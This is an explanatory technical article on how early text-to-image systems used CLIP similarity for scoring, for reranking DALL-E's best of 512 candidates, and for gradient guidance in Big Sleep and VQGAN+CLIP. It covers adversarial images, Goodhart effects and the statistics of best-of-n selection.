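# Adversarial images from CLIP guidance and CLIP reranking in early text-to-image systems

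## What CLIP measures and how image generators used it

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is a pair of neural networks that OpenAI released in January 2021. One network takes an image, the other takes a text, and comparing their outputs gives a single score for how well the two match. In 2021 and 2022, many programs that generated images from text prompts relied on this score. Some of the highest-scoring images scored well because they contained textures in which people saw no subject, or because the words of the prompt were written in the image.

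Suppose a text-to-image program draws a picture for the prompt "a blue dog" and CLIP scores it 0.30. A researcher can publish that score as a measure of how well the program follows prompts. She can also have the program draw 511 more pictures and keep the highest-scoring of the 512. Or she can calculate which small changes to the picture would raise its score to 0.31, make them, and repeat this a few hundred times. The same networks compute the score in all three cases, but a high score is much weaker evidence that the picture shows a blue dog after those few hundred changes than before them.

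### How CLIP learned to match pictures and texts

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, collected 400 million images from the internet, each with the text that accompanied it. To cover a wide spread of subjects they searched with 500,000 queries and took up to 20,000 pairs for each. CLIP's image encoder turns a picture into a vector, which is a list of numbers (512 of them in ViT-B/32, one of the smaller versions). Its text encoder turns a text into a vector of the same length. CLIP similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two:

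$$s(T, I) = \frac{f_{\text{text}}(T) \cdot f_{\text{image}}(I)}{\|f_{\text{text}}(T)\| \, \|f_{\text{image}}(I)\|}$$

The value is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

Training adjusts both encoders so that true pairs get higher cosines than false ones. Each step takes a batch of 32,768 pairs and computes the cosine of every picture with every text. That makes a little over a billion combinations, of which only 32,768 are real. For picture $i$ the penalty is

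$$-\log \frac{\exp\big(s(T_i, I_i)/\tau\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big(s(T_j, I_i)/\tau\big)}$$

and a mirror-image term starts from each text and compares the pictures. The temperature $\tau$ sets how much a difference in cosine counts. Training adjusts it too, and Radford and colleagues capped the multiplier $1/\tau$ at 100. With a multiplier of 100, a text whose cosine is 0.05 above a rival's comes out about 150 times as probable. Small differences are therefore enough for the task, and a true pair has no need of a cosine anywhere near 1.

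*CLIP*, OpenAI's announcement of the model, describes training it to predict which of 32,768 randomly sampled text snippets was actually paired with a given image. OpenAI chose this task because it required less computation than the alternatives it had tried. Its first attempt had a network predict the exact words of each caption. That network learned to recognize the categories of ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, three times more slowly than a simpler one that predicted the caption's words in no particular order. Switching from predicting words to matching images with text then made learning another four times as efficient.

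Matching images to captions within a batch often requires little of the detail in each caption. If a photograph is captioned "a brown horse to the left of a red barn" and no other caption in the batch mentions a horse and a barn, those two words are enough to identify the match. The encoders gain almost nothing by also checking the colours or which side the horse is on. *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words* (2022) makes this argument about word order. Ordinary collections of captioned images hold few pairs whose captions share the same words in different arrangements, so a model can reach a low training loss while ignoring the arrangement. This depends on the data as much as on the loss, since a batch full of brown and white horses on either side of barns would force the encoders to distinguish colour and position.

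CLIP often fails to lower its score when a wrong detail is added to a correct description. In *Half-Truths Break Similarity-Based Retrieval*, Kargi, Uselis and Oh (2026) took short, correct descriptions of photographs and appended one plausible but wrong detail to each, which should reduce the similarity. In their main test, 509 hand-checked comparisons on photographs from the MS-COCO collection, CLIP gave the correct shorter text the higher score only 34.0% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. The figure was 27.8% when the wrong detail was a relation between two things, such as elephants standing away from a log that they were actually near. A version of CLIP that they trained further on single phrases, each against a wrong variant, reached 76.4%. This fits the explanation that the weakness comes from CLIP's training, although the wrong phrases in the extra training were similar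 to those in the test.

OpenAI had listed related weaknesses from the start. CLIP was only slightly better than random guessing at counting objects and at judging the distance to the nearest car, but it did learn to read printed text in images.

### CLIPScore

Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, turned the cosine into a published measure in April 2021. Their subject was image captioning, where the picture is given and a program writes the text. The usual measures compared the program's caption with several human ones, largely by overlapping words. Hessel and colleagues compared it with the picture itself:

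$$\text{CLIPScore} = 2.5 \times \max(\cos, 0)$$

A cosine of 0.30 gives 0.75, and a cosine of −0.05 gives 0. A system's score is the average over its picture-caption pairs. The factor of 2.5 makes the scores easier to read. The researchers never saw a negative cosine and mostly saw values between about zero and 0.4, which the factor stretches to roughly zero to one. They used the ViT-B/32 version of CLIP and cautioned that the factor suits only that version. They also began every caption with "A photo depicts" because this slightly improved the results.

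CLIPScore agreed well with people on plain descriptions of photographs. Across 17,000 expert ratings, its rank correlation with human judgments was 51.2 (100 is perfect), against 44.9 for SPICE, an established measure that needs human captions for comparison. A newer measure that also uses the image scored 50.1. To rule out that CLIP had simply memorized the test pictures, the team collected 250 personal photographs that had never been online and asked people which of two machine captions described each one better. CLIPScore picked the majority's choice in 86% of cases, compared with 72% for always picking the shorter caption. People agreed with one another in 93% of cases. CLIPScore did badly on news captions, which depend on names and events that aren't visible in the picture. It matched human choices for these captions 65% of the time, while METEOR, an older word-based measure, reached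 93%.

CLIP penalizes a caption fairly reliably for losing a word that matches the picture, but much less reliably for adding a wrong detail. In one of their tests, CLIPScore rated a correct caption higher than a copy with one wrong noun phrase, such as "bicycle" for "motorcycle", 87.2% of the time. This doesn't contradict the half-truth result, because the replacement removes a matching word, whereas a half-truth keeps every matching word and adds one that would fit the scene.

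All of these tests measure how well a text fits an existing picture, and none of the pictures or captions were made to score well with CLIP. Hessel and colleagues warned that the score carries the social biases of CLIP's training data. They did not warn about optimizing it, and described using it as a reward for training caption generators as promising future work. In October 2021, *Unifying Multimodal Transformer for Bi-directional Image and Text Generation* extended CLIPScore from captions to generated images. The formula stayed the same, but the evidence that it agrees with human judgment applies less well to generated pictures, because they can differ from photographs in ways that no caption test covers.

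Published scores do not share a scale either, so the same measurement may appear as 0.30, 0.75 or 30. *Faster Diffusion* (2023) notes that some papers multiply the cosine by 2.5 and report values around 0.75, while others report the cosine itself, around 0.3. *PAK-UCB Contextual Bandit* (2024) cites Hessel and colleagues for the definition but multiplies by 100. Lightning AI's *CLIP Score*, the manual page for a software function, also uses 100, as does *GLIDE* (Nichol, Dhariwal and colleagues, 2021), an OpenAI paper on image generation that took the number from the multiplier in CLIP's training.

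Those differences are easy to undo, but differences between versions of CLIP are harder, because each version gives a different cosine for the same picture and text, and no fixed factor converts one into the other. Hessel and colleagues used ViT-B/32, Nichol and colleagues used ViT-B/16, and the software function uses ViT-L/14 by default. Scores from two papers are comparable only if both papers used the same CLIP version, the same scaling factor and the same words, if any, before the prompt.

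An image unrelated to its text can still score well above zero. In Lightning AI's own example, a square of random coloured pixels scores 24.4 out of a nominal 100 against the text "a photo of a cat". This is only one noise image and one version of CLIP (ViT-B/16). Still, if good matches typically score around 30, noise can get most of that score, and a gain of two or three points is large.

### Two older measures, and one that had already failed

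Before CLIP, the common test of whether a generated picture fits its prompt was R-precision, which *AttnGAN* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) borrowed from document search. For each generated picture, a scoring model ranks 100 captions, the true one and 99 chosen at random. R-precision is the share of pictures for which the true caption ranks first, so guessing would give 1%. This again tests whether the model can tell captions apart. The true caption still ranks first for a picture that is only roughly right if the other 99 captions describe something else, so some later work used a harder variant whose wrong captions differ from the true one by a single word.

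Xu and colleagues used the scoring model in *AttnGAN* both to evaluate their generator and to train it, by adding the model's matching score to the training loss. Other groups did the same, and *DSE-GAN* (2022) notes that many generators reported significantly higher R-precision than real images. People had written the captions for the real images, so the blurrier generated images probably didn't match them better by human judgment. They scored higher because the generators had been trained to raise the scoring model's output. This is an example of the Goodhart effect, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, in which optimizing a measure weakens its link to what it stands for.

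The remedy was a held-out scorer, a model not used to make or select the images it scores. *TISE* (2021) replaced the old encoders with CLIP for this reason, and real images then scored well above those from the earlier generators, as they should. *DSE-GAN* also switched to CLIP, using a version with some further training. In the same months that some researchers were adopting CLIP because it was separate from the generators, others were building it into them.

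FID, short for Fréchet Inception Distance, measures something else. As Zhang, Koh and colleagues (2021), in *Cross-Modal Contrastive Learning for Text-to-Image Generation*, explain, it passes a set of generated pictures and a set of real ones through an image classifier named Inception, fits a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution to the classifier's internal features for each set, and takes the distance between the two distributions. With means $\mu$ and covariances $\Sigma$ for the real ($r$) and generated ($g$) sets, the usual formula is

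$$\text{FID} = \|\mu_r - \mu_g\|^2 + \operatorname{Tr}\big(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r \Sigma_g)^{1/2}\big)$$

A lower FID is better. Zhang and colleagues brought the best published value on MS-COCO down from 24.70 to 9.33. FID is calculated without the prompts, so shuffling the pictures among the prompts doesn't change it. For this reason, papers usually report it with a measure of text matching such as R-precision or CLIPScore.

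An adversarial image is one that a model scores highly for reasons people do not recognize as what is being scored. *FuseDream* (Liu, Gong et al., 2021) uses the term for images with a high CLIP score and little relevance to the text. Adversarial images are easily confused with the Goodhart effect, which concerns a measure and shows up in averages, as with R-precision. A single adversarial image proves little about a system's average, but if optimization regularly produces them, the average no longer measures what it used to.

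### Reporting, reranking and guidance

Uses of CLIP similarity differ in how strongly they optimize images for it. Reporting optimizes least, because the images are finished before anyone scores them. A team can still select slightly for CLIP similarity by trying several generator settings and publishing the one with the best CLIPScore, but it chooses among only a handful of candidates.

In CLIP reranking, the generator makes many pictures for one prompt and a program keeps those that CLIP scores as most similar to the prompt. DALL-E, OpenAI's first text-to-image system, did this with up to 512 pictures. Reranking can only select pictures that the generator has produced, so it rarely selects a kind of adversarial image that the generator rarely produces. If such an image turns up once in a million draws, the chance that at least one appears among 512 draws is at most 512 in a million, so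 reranking can select one no more than about once in 2,000 sets, however highly CLIP scores it. If it turns up once in 500 draws, nearly two out of three sets will contain at least one, and reranking will select it every time it appears if CLIP scores it above all the other pictures.

CLIP guidance has no such ceiling. It uses the gradient of the similarity, which gives, for every number that determines the picture, the direction in which a small change would raise the score. In many of the early systems those numbers were a latent code $\xi$, the list from which a generator $g$ produces an image. One step of guidance with step size $\eta$ is then

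$$\xi \leftarrow \xi + \eta \, \nabla_{\xi} \, s\big(T, g(\xi)\big)$$

and the program repeats it many times. Other systems guided a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it bit by bit, by adding a push from CLIP at every step. Either way the search goes wherever the similarity rises, including to pictures that the generator would practically never draw by itself.

A 224 by 224 pixel image, the input size for CLIP's ViT-B/32 model, has 150,528 colour values that a search for a higher score can adjust. If each value shifts slightly in the direction that raises the score, the effects add up, while a person looking at the picture may notice nothing. Searching over a generator's latent code limits this, because the generator can only produce certain pictures, mostly natural-looking ones. The strength of this limit depends on the generator, and it was often weaker than people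 had hoped.

CLIP guidance also produced recognizable and often striking pictures from models that had not been trained to follow a prompt. But CLIPScore is harder to interpret for these pictures, because CLIP is used both to make them and to evaluate them, as the older R-precision encoders were. *GLIDE* uses CLIP for reporting, reranking and guidance, and its human raters judged that one form of guidance followed the prompts better while the other received higher CLIP scores.

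### From January 2021 to 2022

- **January 2021.** OpenAI presents DALL-E and CLIP together and releases CLIP for anyone to use, but keeps DALL-E to itself. In the same month Ryan Murdock joins CLIP to BigGAN, an existing image generator, and names the result Big Sleep.
- **Spring and summer 2021.** Katherine Crowson and others replace BigGAN with VQGAN, a newer generator. VQGAN+CLIP spreads through free online notebooks and social media. Crowson goes on to guide diffusion models with CLIP.
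- **April 2021.** Hessel and colleagues publish CLIPScore for captions. By October it is in use for generated images.
- **December 2021.** Liu and colleagues publish *FuseDream*, which tries to make CLIP harder to fool by scoring many altered copies of each picture. *GLIDE* compares CLIP guidance with a method that needs no CLIP. Dream Fields applies CLIP guidance to three-dimensional objects.
- **September 2022.** *DSE-GAN* reports R-precision with a CLIP scorer that it describes as separate from training, by which time a reader could no longer take that separation for granted.

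## DALL-E: choosing the best of 512 images by CLIP similarity

For almost every DALL-E picture it published in early 2021, OpenAI generated a batch of 512 and used CLIP similarity to choose which ones to show. CLIP was not used to generate the pictures.

### How DALL-E produced its candidates

DALL-E generates a picture one token at a time, as a language model generates text. Ramesh, Pavlov and colleagues (2021), in *Zero-Shot Text-to-Image Generation*, first trained a network that compresses a picture of 256 by 256 pixels into a grid of 32 by 32 tokens, with 8,192 possible values for each token. A decoder turns the tokens back into pixels. The compression sometimes loses fine detail, such as the texture of fur or the lettering on a shop. The researchers then trained a transformer with 12 billion parameters, the type of network behind GPT-3, on 250 million captioned pictures from the internet.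 It takes a caption of up to 256 tokens and predicts the 1,024 picture tokens in order, each from the caption and the picture tokens before it.

Each prediction is a list of probabilities, and the program draws the next token at random according to those probabilities. A second run on the same caption therefore gives a different picture. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At 1.0 the program uses the probabilities unchanged, and at lower values it picks the likelier tokens more often.

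According to OpenAI's *DALL·E* (2021), the web page that introduced the system, DALL-E tended to mix up the colours of objects as captions named more of them. Rewording such a caption without changing its meaning often produced no correct pictures.

### Reranking and its reported results

DALL-E's images for the same caption varied, so reranking kept those with the highest CLIP similarity out of 512. Ramesh and colleagues compared reranking to the matching loss in *AttnGAN*, whose scoring model also helped train the generator. DALL-E's reranking was a milder use of the scores, because they were never fed back into the generator.

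The web page showed the top 32 of 512 images for each caption. OpenAI did no further selection by hand, except for the thumbnails and standalone images. The paper's side-by-side comparison with older systems shows only the best of 512, and Ramesh and colleagues also used 512 candidates for their other samples unless they noted otherwise. Generating this many candidates takes a lot of compute. A test on 30,000 captions, the number they used for FID, would require generating about 15 million images to keep 30,000.

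OpenAI wrote that reranking "can have a dramatic impact on sample quality". The paper's numerical evidence is a plot of FID and Inception Score against the number of candidates. Inception Score, which uses the same image classifier as FID, rises when the classifier assigns each picture confidently to one category and the set as a whole covers many categories. Both measures improved clearly up to 32 candidates, with diminishing returns after that.

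Neither measure uses CLIP, so the improvement isn't circular the way a higher CLIPScore would have been. The measures also don't use the captions, so the plot is evidence that the selected pictures looked more like real photographs as a set, but it doesn't show how much better they matched their captions.

Ramesh and colleagues asked people to compare DALL-E's pictures with those of DF-GAN, an earlier generator. For each of 1,000 captions, five workers saw one picture from each system. The majority found DALL-E's picture the better match to the caption 93.3% of the time and the more realistic one 90.0% of the time. DF-GAN had the advantage of training on MS-COCO, the collection that supplied the captions. However, by the paper's general rule, DALL-E's picture was the best of 512, which gave it an advantage too, since the paper mentions no selection for DF-GAN. The result is good evidence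 for DALL-E and reranking together, but it doesn't show how much each contributed.

### How much selection 512 candidates allow

Some arithmetic gives a sense of how strongly this procedure selects. It is an illustration, and it assumes that the CLIP similarities of DALL-E's pictures for one caption follow a normal distribution. For the largest of $n$ independent normal draws, Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, give the approximation

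$$\text{expected maximum} \approx (0.2069 \ln \ln n + 0.942)^4$$

in standard deviations above the mean. This comes to 2.07 for 32 draws and 3.04 for 512. The first 32 pictures thus bring two thirds of the gain, and the other 480 add less than one standard deviation. That alone could explain why FID and Inception Score levelled off after 32. The web page's top 32 of 512 would average about 2.0 standard deviations above the mean, which makes them about as selective as the best of 32.

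A second quantity describes how far selection moves the published pictures away from DALL-E's ordinary output. Take a picture that scores higher than a fraction $u$ of everything DALL-E would draw for the caption. It is $n u^{n-1}$ times as likely to come out as the best of $n$ as it is to come out of a single draw. With 512 candidates, the factor is about 3 for a picture that beats 99% of the others and about 307 for one that beats 99.9%. It never exceeds 512. The Kullback-Leibler divergence is the average logarithm of this factor over the selected pictures:

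$$\int_0^1 n u^{n-1} \ln\big(n u^{n-1}\big)\, du = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

For $n = 512$ the formula gives 5.24 nats, the unit for natural logarithms, which corresponds to a typical factor of about 190. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses this formula for picking the best of several language model answers. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that it is only an upper bound in general, because a generator with few possible outputs will repeat itself, and selection then has less effect. The formula is nearly exact when repeats are very unlikely. This should be true of DALL-E, which should almost never draw the same picture twice in 512 attempts because each picture has 1,024 tokens with 8,192 possible values each.

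The gain in score overstates the gain in true match, since a top score is partly luck. Gao and colleagues model this by writing the score as true quality $X$ plus independent noise $Z$. If both are normal, the expected real part of a gain in score is

$$\text{real gain} = \text{gain in score} \times \frac{\operatorname{Var}(X)}{\operatorname{Var}(X) + \operatorname{Var}(Z)}$$

Suppose that true match has a variance of 1 and the noise a variance of 3. The score then has a variance of 4, a standard deviation of 2, and a correlation of 0.5 with true match. The best of 512 images is expected to score 3.04 standard deviations, or 6.08 points, above the mean. A quarter of those points, 1.52, come from better true match. Because true match has a standard deviation of 1, the chosen image is expected to be 1.52 standard deviations above the mean in true match, half as many as in score. The correlation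 of 0.5 is made up for this example, and nobody has published the figure for DALL-E's candidates.

| Pictures drawn | Expected best score (standard deviations) | Divergence (nats) | Expected true match at correlation 0.5 (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 2.07 | 2.50 | 1.03 |
| 256 | 2.82 | 4.55 | 1.41 |
| 512 | 3.04 | 5.24 | 1.52 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.87 | 12.82 | 2.43 |

In this model, more candidates always help, if only a little, but with a real scorer they can eventually make the choice worse. Gao and colleagues had small reward models choose among a language model's answers and used a larger reward model in place of human judgment. As the number of candidates grew, the larger model's score for the chosen answers first rose and then fell. Independent normal noise can't produce that fall. One possible cause is a class of bad answers that the small models score extremely highly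 and that turn up only in large batches. If DALL-E's output contained pictures like this, the real gain from 512 candidates would be smaller than the table suggests.

Recent work supports the normal model as a first approximation. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) found that optimizing language models against a learned reward closely resembles choosing among independent normal draws with noisy feedback. They also proved that a divergence of $K$ nats can raise a normally distributed reward by at most $\sqrt{2K}$ standard deviations, whatever the optimization method. If CLIP similarity is normally distributed, a divergence of 5.24 nats can therefore raise it by at most 3.24 standard deviations. Picking the best of 512 raises it by 3.04, so a method that raises the score much further must diverge more from the generator's ordinary output.

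### What reranking gained against GLIDE

Nichol and colleagues indirectly provide the missing comparison. They had people compare pictures from GLIDE, OpenAI's later diffusion model, with pictures from DALL-E, with and without CLIP reranking of DALL-E's pictures. They did not rerank GLIDE's pictures. Each percentage in the table is based on 1,000 comparisons, with a tie counted as half a win for each system.

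| DALL-E's pictures | DALL-E's temperature | GLIDE wins on caption match | GLIDE wins on photorealism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not reranked | 1.0 | 83% | 91% |
| Reranked | 1.0 | 71% | 89% |
| Not reranked | 0.85 | 80% | 84% |
| Reranked | 0.85 | 69% | 87% |
| Reranked, against blurred GLIDE pictures | 1.0 | 63% | 72% |
| Reranked, against blurred GLIDE pictures | 0.85 | 61% | 66% |

Reranking cut GLIDE's win rate on caption match by 12 points at one temperature and 11 at the other. With 1,000 comparisons per figure, chance would rarely produce a difference of more than about 4 points, so reranking did improve caption match as judged by people, not just as scored by CLIP. On photorealism, GLIDE's win rate fell by 2 points at one temperature and rose by 3 at the other, differences that chance alone could produce.

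The last two rows help explain why reranking did so little for realism. In these, Nichol and colleagues passed GLIDE's pictures through DALL-E's compression network, which blurred them in the same way as DALL-E's own. GLIDE's lead on photorealism shrank by 17 points at temperature 1.0 and by 21 at 0.85, so a good part of DALL-E's disadvantage came from the blur. Drawing more candidates cannot remove the blur, because every candidate passes through the same decoder. The improvement in FID is consistent with this, because FID also depends on what the pictures contain. A set with more of the right objects can come closer to real photographs even if each picture is just as blurry.

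Nichol and colleagues do not report how many images CLIP chose from in the comparisons behind these win rates. One of their sample figures shows the best of 256 at temperature 0.85, while the larger grids of DALL-E samples show the top 16 of 512. The uncertainty matters little for interpreting the win rates, because the expected best score is only 0.22 standard deviations higher with 512 candidates than with 256.

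The win rates also allow a rough check on the made-up correlation of 0.5. The paper converts other win rates into Elo ratings, the system used in chess. By the same conversion, a reranked DALL-E picture would beat an unreranked one on caption match about two times in three. In the normal model, a correlation of 0.5 would make that nearly nine in ten, while about 0.2 would give two in three. The true correlation was probably somewhat higher than 0.2, since ties and careless answers pull win rates towards one half. Still, choosing from 512 candidates seems to have improved caption match a good deal less than the illustration suggests.

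### Errors that survive selection

Reranking seldom turns up images that DALL-E would almost never draw, but it can leave common errors in place, or make them more common.

One of OpenAI's test captions, "a hedgehog wearing a red hat, yellow gloves, blue shirt, and green pants", shows how an error can survive reranking. Suppose DALL-E always draws the four garments in the four colours but assigns the colours at random. There are 24 possible assignments, so about 21 of the 512 pictures will be right. A scorer that only checked whether the garments and colours were present would pick a correct picture one time in 24, the same as with no selection. Its choice would depend on other things, such as how clearly the hat is visible. CLIP is somewhat sensitive to which colour goes with which garment, but the half-truth tests on photographs suggest that it is weak at this kind of detail.

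Choosing images by CLIP similarity makes an error more common among the selected images if the error raises their scores. Written text is a likely example, because CLIP similarity rises when the prompt's words appear in the image. DALL-E could sometimes draw legible text. Ramesh and colleagues show a neon sign reading "backprop", which the caption had asked for. If DALL-E occasionally wrote a caption's words without being asked, those images would have tended to rank higher.

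No study appears to have measured how often either happened with DALL-E. That would require people to rate the rejected candidates as well as the chosen ones, and neither OpenAI paper reports such ratings. Outside researchers couldn't easily collect them because OpenAI kept the model private.

The closest human evaluation is of later generators, DALL-E 3 and SD-XL. For *GenAI-Bench* (2024), each generator made nine pictures for each of 800 prompts, and three annotators rated how well each picture matched its prompt on a scale from 1 to 5. DALL-E 3's pictures averaged 4.03 when chosen at random, 4.01 when chosen by highest CLIPScore, and 4.61 when chosen by highest human rating. For SD-XL the averages were 3.30, 3.37 and 3.95. Choosing by CLIPScore therefore achieved about a tenth of the possible improvement over a random choice for SD-XL and none for DALL-E 3. VQAScore, which uses a visual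 question-answering model to judge whether a picture shows the prompt, achieved roughly 40% for both generators.

CLIP reranking probably helped the original DALL-E more than it helps newer generators, because DALL-E's mistakes were cruder. Older generators often leave out an object, which CLIP can detect. Newer ones mostly get the objects right but fail on counts, comparisons and negations, which CLIP is worse at judging. The SD-XL results in *GenAI-Bench* fit this explanation. Choosing images by CLIPScore raised the rating by 0.12 on basic prompts but only by 0.04 on prompts that required reasoning about such things.

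Selecting images by CLIP similarity can also reduce their visual appeal and variety. In *Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps*, Ma, Tong and colleagues (2025) used CLIP to choose among about 96 images per prompt from FLUX.1-dev, a newer diffusion model. CLIPScore rose from 0.71 to 0.82, while a score for visual appeal fell from 5.79 to 5.68. An overall grade from a language model that can view images still improved, from 84.29 to 86.15 out of 100. In another test, where CLIP chose images for fixed categories such as animal species, the selected images became less varied as the number of candidates grew.

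Ma and colleagues call this "verifier hacking" but distinguish it from using a CLIP score to retrain the generator, which can make it produce only one high-scoring type of picture.

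## Big Sleep and VQGAN+CLIP: changing an image step by step to raise its CLIP similarity

Big Sleep and VQGAN+CLIP use CLIP to guide image generators that other researchers had trained for different purposes. This let people build text-to-image systems from freely available models while OpenAI kept DALL-E private.

### How the two programs spread

Within a day of CLIP's release on January 5, 2021, several people were using it to guide image generators, according to ML Berkeley's *Alien Dreams*, a history of the art scene that followed. A couple of weeks later, Ryan Murdock, a cognitive neuroscience student at the University of Utah, released Big Sleep. Its generator is BigGAN, which Google had trained on photographs from ImageNet's 1,000 categories. Murdock said in Digital Trends' *The BigSleep A.I. is like Google Image Search* that generating one 512-by-512-pixel image took about three minutes.

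Murdock got CLIP working with VQGAN on March 4, as Vice's *AI Generated Art Scene Explodes as Hackers Create Groundbreaking New Tools* reported. Katherine Crowson developed nearly the same method at the same time and published it in April as a notebook, a program that anyone can run on Google's computers from a web browser. Crowson, Biderman and colleagues (2022) acknowledge Murdock's unreleased parallel work in *VQGAN-CLIP*. In late June a Twitter account for AI art shared Crowson's tutorial. By the time the paper appeared, people had used the method more than 10 million times through commercial websites.

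### How often Big Sleep worked

Colton, Smith and colleagues, including Murdock, tested Big Sleep in *Generative Search Engines* (2021). They used 50 text prompts and another 50 prompts that were each paired with a target image to resemble. They generated 25 pictures for each prompt and recorded the share they would be willing to show people. That share was about 20% for subjects in the style of a named artist, 5% for imagined scenes and 2% when the picture also had to resemble a target. Among the imagined scenes, it ranged from 25% for "A church in a desert" to zero for "A palace with no windows".

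A professional tattoo artist who looked through 2,000 pictures for design ideas, in batches of 25, was more lenient. The artist rejected 10 per batch on sight, mostly because they didn't match the prompt.

Some failures came from BigGAN, which usually produces a dog or a bird from a random starting point. Many finished pictures still looked like one. Colton and colleagues reduced this by drawing 20 random starting points and keeping the one that CLIP placed closest to the prompt and furthest from "dog" and "bird". AI Weirdness' *Searching for Bernie* describes a run for "Tyrannosaurus Rex with lasers" in which the image gained finer and finer texture but still looked like a dog. The image could have been becoming adversarial, but the post gives no scores.

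Other runs collapsed. A picture for "Spiderman delivering pizza" had begun to show something like Spider-Man with a slice when it dissolved into white. The same post reports that such collapses, into blank areas, spots or stripes, happened all the time. These are probably not adversarial images, because the search failed to raise their CLIP score. Colton and colleagues saw the score either level off during a run or plunge below zero, so CLIP would have scored the collapsed pictures badly.

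CLIP similarity was a useful guide for pictures of architecture. Colton and colleagues found that those reaching a score of 0.29 almost always matched the prompt, though on closer inspection about one in five showed buildings too confused to take design ideas from. Optimizing after the score levelled off changed little. Of 500 pictures taken at that point, only about 10% differed much from the best picture in the full 300 steps.

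### One VQGAN+CLIP run

VQGAN compresses images much as the first stage of DALL-E does. Its encoder turns an image into a grid of vectors and replaces each vector with the nearest entry in a fixed list called the codebook.

1. The program starts from random pixel values and encodes them as a latent code, which here is the grid of vectors. A user who wants to edit an existing picture supplies that picture instead.
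2. It replaces each vector with the nearest codebook entry and decodes the grid into a picture.
3. It cuts many random crops from the picture and alters them with flips, shifts, tilts, changes of perspective and colour, and added noise.
4. CLIP turns every altered crop into a vector, and the program measures how far each lies from the prompt's vector.
5. The program averages these distances and computes the gradient of the average with respect to the latent code. Replacing a vector with its nearest codebook entry has no useful gradient, so the program passes the gradient through that step as if nothing had happened there.
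6. It shifts the latent code slightly in the direction that lowers the average distance and returns to step 2 with new crops.

The distance in step 4 is the squared spherical distance, the square of the angle between the two vectors. For $K$ altered crops $I_k$ the average is

$$L_{\text{CLIP}} = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \big(\arccos s(T, I_k)\big)^2$$

The angle shrinks as the cosine grows, so lowering this distance raises CLIP similarity. Using the squared angle instead of the cosine makes little practical difference. Raising the cosine by 0.01 lowers the squared angle by about 0.027 if the cosine is 0.3 and by about 0.030 if it is 0.1.

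Crowson and colleagues add a penalty on large numbers in the latent code:

$$\text{Loss} = L_{\text{CLIP}} + \alpha \cdot \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} z_i^2$$

Here $z_i$ are the $N$ numbers in the latent code and $\alpha$ is the penalty's weight, which they reduce during the run. They run Adam, a standard method that adapts the step size for each number to its recent gradients, for 400 iterations with a learning rate of 0.15.

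The paper doesn't give the number of crops. Sloan (2021), in *The cutouts*, found that most of the notebooks he read used between 32 and 40, limited mainly by computer memory. A hosted version of the method, *vqgan-clip* by the user bfirsh, shows a run with 64 crops and 250 iterations. With 32 crops and 400 iterations, CLIP scores 12,800 crops to make one picture. Each score also comes with a gradient, whereas DALL-E's reranking used 512 scores and no gradients.

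### How far the score rises

A test by Roboflow (2021), a computer vision company, suggests how much more guidance can raise CLIP similarity than selection can. Its co-founder Brad Dwyer had run an online game in which people drew a prompt and CLIP ranked their drawings. More than 3,000 people drew "raccoon driving a tractor", and the highest-scoring drawing had a CLIP similarity of 0.425. Dwyer's best VQGAN+CLIP picture reached 0.564. Across all prompts, the highest score among more than 100,000 drawings was 0.460, and that drawing contained writing. No photograph-caption pair in a sample of one million scored as high as the best drawing or the VQGAN+CLIP picture.

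The comparison covers one prompt, and Dwyer tried various settings and prompt wordings. But 0.564 is well above the cosines Hessel and colleagues saw when they tested CLIPScore on captions, which rarely exceeded 0.4. If Dwyer used the same version of CLIP, the CLIPScore would be 1.41 by their formula, on a scale meant to run from about zero to one. Their evidence that CLIPScore agrees with human judgments doesn't cover scores that high.

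A picture can score this high without being adversarial. Dwyer thought his first results for the prompt were pretty good, though not in the style he wanted. The score is still inflated, because nobody would conclude from it that the picture shows a raccoon on a tractor better than every human drawing does.

### Stray textures, muddle and repeated subjects

The pictures often had the same kinds of defects. Crowson and colleagues report that without constraints they tended to lack structure. Augmentation helped, but patches of unwanted texture often remained. Subjects also appeared several times when the prompt asked for one, and some pictures contained words from the prompt as written text.

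The realistic texture and the muddled arrangement probably have the same cause. The original VQGAN system paired its codebook with a transformer that learned from real pictures which entries belong next to one another. VQGAN+CLIP omits the transformer and lets the search combine entries freely. The decoder can still make each small area look like part of a photograph, but only the CLIP score reflects whether the areas belong together. That score is a weak measure of arrangement, so a patch of fur can remain in the sky if it doesn't lower the score.

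The penalty on the latent code works against such patches. Setting aside the codebook step, the search comes to rest where the two parts of the loss balance for every number:

$$z_i = -\frac{N}{2\alpha} \frac{\partial L_{\text{CLIP}}}{\partial z_i}$$

Only numbers that substantially affect the CLIP distance can then stay large, and the rest must be close to zero. This removes texture that has little effect on the CLIP score, but it can't remove texture that raises the score, which is the kind found in adversarial images.

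Repetition, by contrast, arises because the program compares every crop with the whole prompt, so a crop that misses the subject scores poorly. If a sailboat 100 pixels across sits in the centre of a picture 512 pixels wide and high, only about 19% of the possible crops 224 pixels across contain the whole boat. The other 81% would score better if they contained a whole boat, so the gradient pushes the picture towards having more boats. Larger crops weaken this pressure, since every crop 368 pixels across contains the central boat. But even a crop that shows the whole picture does little to discourage extra boats, because CLIP is poor at counting.

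*CLIPDraw* (Frans, Soros and Witkowski, 2021) had the same problem, although it made drawings from brush strokes and didn't use VQGAN. It also scored random crops, and a prompt for a painting of "a sailboat" produced many sailboats. Penalizing similarity to the phrase "many sailboats" left a single boat in the centre. This suggests that the repetition comes from the crops or from CLIP, not from the generator, but it is only one example, and Frans, Soros and Witkowski found that such negative prompts often had no visible effect.

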